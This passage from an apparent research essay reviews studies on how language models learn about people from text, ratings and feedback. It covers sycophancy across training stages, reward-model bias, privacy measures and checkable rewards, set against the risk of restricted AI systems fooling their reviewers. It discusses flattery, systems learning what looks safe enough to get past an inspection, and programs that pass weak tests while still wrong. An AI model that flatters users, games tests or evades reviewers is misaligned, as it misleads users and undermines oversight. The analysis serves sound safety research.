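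The gap is clearer when people deal with the same partner repeatedly. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained counterparts on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product, and the buyer decides whether to believe the description. They repeat this 20 times, so the buyer can learn whether the seller is honest. Base models predicted the buyers' decisions better in 32 of 36 comparisons, and did better in 213 of 235 across all the games. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do did not close the gap.

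The result reversed for one-off games and for choices between lotteries, where people more often do what theory recommends. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart conclude that post-training moves a model's predictions towards behaviour people endorse and away from how they actually behave.

Post-training made models worse at predicting when a buyer will stop trusting a seller, which is close to the ability that designers of restricted systems worry about. Post-training includes more than ratings, however, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) comes closer to isolating it, and found that training on human preferences did not by itself make a model's responses more like people's, and could make them less so. Training on responses written by people substantially reduced the difference between the model's responses and people's.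 Similarly, Centaur, the model trained on choices from psychology experiments, predicted behaviour in new tasks better than its base model did. Models seem to learn more about how people behave from records of their behaviour than from their stated preferences.

Those experiments did not test how well models predict approval, which is what ratings record. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a base model could predict it without human labels. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model pairs of answers and had it label which was more helpful and harmless. Their method starts with eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time, favouring sets in which the model can guess each label from the others. It also corrects contradictions, such as A beating B while B beats A. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on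 the resulting labels.

The resulting model agreed with the majority of four human judges on 68.0% of new pairs, compared with 65.5% for the same model trained on human labels. With only 933 test pairs, the difference could be chance. Simply asking the base model often worked no better than guessing. The base model therefore contained a usable concept of what people approve of but did not reliably apply it without help. Picking one such concept out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, which a modest set of ratings can supply.

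The method failed when the researchers invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model did no better than chance at choosing that reader's favourites. It could have learned this preference from ratings, but not from general text. A restricted system's reviewers may have equally particular blind spots that its training text is unlikely to mention, such as a kind of crack that one team of bridge engineers tends to overlook.

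Reward models reflect both the ratings they were trained on and the text used in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama did so for words about individual achievement and freedom. They found the same split in the pre-trained Gemma and Llama models.

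The researchers then trained new reward models from both families on identical preferences. The gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more in their experiments. Even that much data did not close the gap between either family and reward models built on Qwen. A reward model's scores therefore partly reflect its base model as well as its raters' tastes.

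### Flattery before a model's first rating

Sycophancy has a similar history. Between pre-training and training on preferences, developers usually train a model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues tested three open models after each step. After pre-training, the models sided with users who stated an opinion 71–72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. After fine-tuning, they did so 80–92% of the time. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

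The pattern depends on what counts as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that other studies often combine. Every base model tested moved towards an answer suggested in the question, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models seldom dropped an answer they had already given just because the user objected, and every post-trained version did so more often than its base.

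*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found both behaviours before post-training in most of the 30 model lineages it followed. The results may differ because Yao and colleagues had models defend their own correct answers to factual questions, whereas Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves and mainly used moral questions. In one OLMo 3 model, user disagreement initially made a changed answer 24 percentage points more likely, and 59 points more likely soon after developers added training data that contained instructions. So some of what models seem to learn from general text may come from material that resembles conversations with an assistant.

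Post-training had more influence on which questions a model gave in on under pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for the final version of Tülu 3, an open model, after accounting for answers that changed without any pressure. Predicting from an earlier version, saved just after preference training, removed 85% of the remaining error. Predicting from a different assistant built from the same base removed only 19%. Two models can therefore be equally sycophantic on average but give in on different questions.

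Evidence from inside a model also suggests that training strengthens existing mechanisms. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the effects of attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, in a Llama base model and its instruction-tuned version. The ten strongest heads early in the network were more than twice as influential after tuning, while the effects of the ten strongest late heads were almost identical in both models.

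Ratings could still be a cause of flattery. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote a sizable share of the example answers used for fine-tuning, and that those models had already learned from preferences. A new model could pick up flattery from these examples before anyone rated its own answers.

### Systems with and without human text

Ratings seem to add little general knowledge of people to a system that starts from human text. They mainly affect which parts of its knowledge the system acts on, and they add tastes peculiar to the raters. A physics system built on a language model would have learned how people argue, doubt and trust even if nobody had ever rated it. Garrabrant's rule against reasoning about people would be hard to enforce in that system with or without feedback.

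Ratings matter more to a system that has never read human text. Suppose engineers train such a system from scratch to design bridges, and score its designs by eye. Their scores would be most of its evidence about people, and the rest would come from the tasks themselves. Without language, it could not learn that people enjoy flattery, but it could learn which shapes look safe to an engineer, which may be the fact about people most likely to undermine an inspection.

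The evidence for language models is fairly good. All the experiments used models trained on large amounts of text, so the conclusion about systems trained without text rests on reasoning about what ratings contain.

### Memory, deletion and privacy

Wiping a system's memory between sessions removes its record of each user. The transcripts that Binz and colleagues collected suggest that some of that record does little to improve prediction. They told models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available. This changed prediction accuracy by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Past choices may reveal more than these facts do. Even so, wiping the memory leaves everything the system learned from text and from other people's ratings.

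Deleting a user's data removes stored conversations and keeps them out of later training, but it does not change a model that has already learned from them. Even if developers retrained the model from scratch without that user's data, the pooled result would barely change.

Differential privacy turns that observation into a guarantee. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, proposed it as a measure of the extra risk to someone's privacy from taking part in a database. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's records, and let M be a training method that includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

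P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so adding one person's data cannot make any result more than about 10.5% more likely. In its guidelines for checking such guarantees, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the technique as quantifying the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset.

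The guarantee does not cover what a dataset teaches about people in general. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then charges a smoker more. She pays more whether or not she took part in the study, because the insurer learned about smokers and already knew she was one. A stricter goal, proposed in 1977, was that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved that this is impossible to achieve in general. Similarly, a restricted system can learn from other people what is likely to convince its reviewer, even if she has never rated an answer.

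In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the developer could measure how much people like agreement almost as precisely under a strict privacy guarantee as without one. One person can change the number who chose agreement by at most one, so a standard way to protect that person is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 votes, which adds an error of about 0.14 percentage points to the 60% result. The ordinary sampling error is already about half a point.

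Noise of this size would hide a taste that only ten people shared, but not the preferences of a vulnerable 2%, who would number 200. The guarantee also weakens as the group grows, because the factor is e^(kε) for k people. For 2,000 people at ε = 0.1, it is e^200, which gives no protection. Training a large model privately takes more noise than publishing one count, because the developer has to protect every update. But a method that hid what thousands of raters have in common would also remove the reason for collecting their ratings.

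Developers could instead refuse to train on any data from deployment, the period when people use the finished system. This does more for a restricted system than deletion or differential privacy, because its reviewers' verdicts would never enter its training. It could not learn which of its reports got past them, and no new ratings would correct the mistakes in its reward model. The system would keep whatever it had learned from earlier raters. Developers would also have to apply the rule to successors, since a new model can learn from text the old one wrote. They could still use people's reactions to choose which version to release.

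### Ratings from another AI

Another way to avoid human raters is to have an AI compare the answers. In Constitutional AI, for example, people write a set of principles and a language model judges which of two answers follows them better. Liu and colleagues describe such AI judgements as a much cheaper substitute for human comparisons and say they can perform about as well on summaries and dialogue.

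A model that stands in well for human raters passes on human taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that a model applying a principle relies on its pre-training text for what the words mean, so a model asked which answer is more "respectful" uses what people have written about respect. Its judgement may also reflect ratings of its own earlier answers. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained Llama on labels from GPT-4o, it matched human judgements on 65.2% of pairs, almost exactly the same as when they trained it on human labels. They suggest that the human data used to train commercial models may limit how well those models judge.

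A rater that has learned only from text can have the same effect. In another experiment, the researchers had a pre-trained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers without human help and used the labels to build a reward model. They trained one assistant against it and another against a reward model built on human labels. A third reward model, from Anthropic's production work, scored both assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

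AI ratings do keep out some information, because they contain no new evidence about how a particular group of reviewers reacts unless the AI learned from that group. They can also replace human tastes with the AI's own. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model. A system trained to satisfy that preference would learn something about AI raters that may not help it with people.

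### Editing feedback and filtering text

Developers can also keep human ratings but change which answers training rewards. They might reverse the labels on selected comparisons, which made one reward model much less favourable to toxic answers, or lower the reward for answers that agree with users who are wrong. Either method can remove most of a known preference from the training signal and leave the rest of the feedback intact.

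This works only for preferences that someone has noticed and can detect reliably. Movva and colleagues found features that captured only part of what reward models had learned, so an editor working from their list would miss the rest. Testing the edited model's average sycophancy isn't enough either, because models with similar averages give in on different questions. When Huang and Cai used an earlier version of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 to flag questions, 90% of the flagged questions were among those where the final model gave in most. When they used a related model instead, the figure was 50%.

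Editing feedback also leaves the pre-training text unchanged. Developers could filter that text too, by removing documents on a subject before pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with text relevant to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Christian and colleagues cite the paper among the evidence that filtering makes models safer against people who deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour.

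Knowledge of biological weapons is much easier to filter out of training data than knowledge of people. A filter can discard papers on dangerous pathogens and keep most of the other text. Knowledge of people is spread across novels, reviews, court judgments and even physics textbooks, which are written with students' likely confusion in mind. The base models that gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source did not need a manual on persuasion to learn this. Removing such manuals might remove some specialised techniques, but a filter strict enough to remove ordinary social knowledge would have to discard most human writing.

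A narrower filter might still change behaviour. One OLMo 3 model gave way more after developers introduced instructions, which suggests that removing conversation-like data could make a base model less inclined to give way. The evidence is mixed, because another model, Apertus, stayed fairly resistant throughout pre-training even though its data included instruction-style sources. A model that gives way less may still know just as much about people. The system could also use ratings or a user's messages to relearn some of what the filter removes, and Christiano's objection to relying on secrecy applies to whatever remains.

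### Scores that need no rater

Checkable rewards remove human judgement from scoring. To train a system to prove theorems, for example, developers state each theorem in a formal language with exact rules for each step, and the system writes a proof in that language. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones and that the last line is the theorem, then returns 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the steps that led to successful proofs more likely.

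A software test works similarly. Developers might ask for a program that sorts a list, run it on 100 lists and check whether each output is in the correct order. The score could be the share of tests it passes, or 1 only if it passes them all. For mathematics problems with a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, as an example of this approach.

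Scores from proof checkers and software tests contain much less information about people than votes do. A theorem and its proof fully determine the checker's verdict, so the verdict adds no information about anyone's preferences. A rater's vote between two answers also depends on the rater, and a system learns about people from that part of the vote. Shapira and colleagues, who worked out how training amplifies flattery, draw a similar distinction. A learned reward that favours agreement may accurately reflect what raters like, whereas a proof checker or software test that favours wrong answers has been specified badly.

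A checkable reward does not erase what a model knew already. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both finish with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, the usual technical name for checkable ones, after they have learned from human text, example answers and preferences. Yang and colleagues compared the models before and after this last stage:

| Test of sycophancy | OLMo 3 before | OLMo 3 after | Tülu 3 before | Tülu 3 after |
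|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | 63.8% | 67.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with a user's opinion | 81.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flattery in personal advice | 87.9% | 86.8% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the changes were small, but OLMo 3 became 11.7 percentage points more likely to side with users' opinions, a larger increase than any from preference training in the study. Yang and colleagues could not trace the increase to particular training examples, because the developers released only prompts and rewards for this stage. A program that checks answers should not reward agreement itself, so the training may have strengthened a habit that the model already had. Switching to checkable rewards late in training does not guarantee that a model will avoid flattery.

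Models that skip the intermediate training stages, which use example answers and ratings, keep more of the pattern their base model learned from text. Huang and Cai examined five versions of OLMo 3 that developers had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Knowing the base model's pattern removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error in predicting which questions these versions would give way on. It removed at most 15% for six models that had also learned from preferences.

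Reasoning training also made models slightly worse at predicting people in the psychology experiments, which fits the idea that rewarding correct answers makes models less likely to imitate human mistakes. The models may still have their knowledge of those mistakes, since a model could stop imitating an error and still be able to recognise when a person is likely to make it.

A system that learned only from a proof checker, without human text, would come much closer to the original proposal. It would still learn something about people from the problems it was given. A list of theorems reflects what mathematicians find interesting, and a set of software tests reflects which faults programmers think to look for. If the tests are as simple as those a human reviewer would run, the system can learn to write programs that pass both sets of tests but are still wrong.

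People also decide which finished version to use, but systems with no earlier training in pleasing people learn very little from this choice. Developers could reduce even that by writing down a technical standard in advance and choosing the version that best meets it, rather than relying on reviewers' impressions.

The main drawback is that the system would be less useful, since a program cannot score most tasks. Hubinger adds that a STEM AI might speed up the development of other advanced AI without helping to make it safe. He also thinks that the best possible STEM AI would probably have goals that conflict with people's. He hopes that inspection could prevent this in practice, and that inspection would be easier if the system did not reason about people.

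The table below shows how each measure affects five sources of knowledge about people. "Open" means the measure leaves the source largely unchanged.

| Measure | One user's history | Pooled ratings | Human text | Choice of tasks and tests | Choice between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between sessions | Closed once the session ends | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Deleting a user's data | Stored records removed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
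| Differential privacy for ratings | Limits what training reveals about one rater | Hides rare tastes, leaves common ones | Open | Open | Open |
| No training on deployment data | Closed as a source for training, open to memory | Closed to users, open to earlier raters | Open | Open | Open |
| Ratings by another AI | Open to memory | Human taste arrives second-hand | Open, and shapes the AI's ratings | Open | Open |
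| Editing feedback by feature | Open to memory | Known preferences reduced | Open | Open | Open |
| Filtering training text | Open to memory | Open | Narrow subjects removed, general knowledge left | Open | Open |
| Checkable rewards on a language model | Open to memory | Closed for that stage only | Open | Open | Open |
| Checkable rewards only, with no human text or memory | Closed once the session ends | Closed | Closed | Open | Open, but conveys little |
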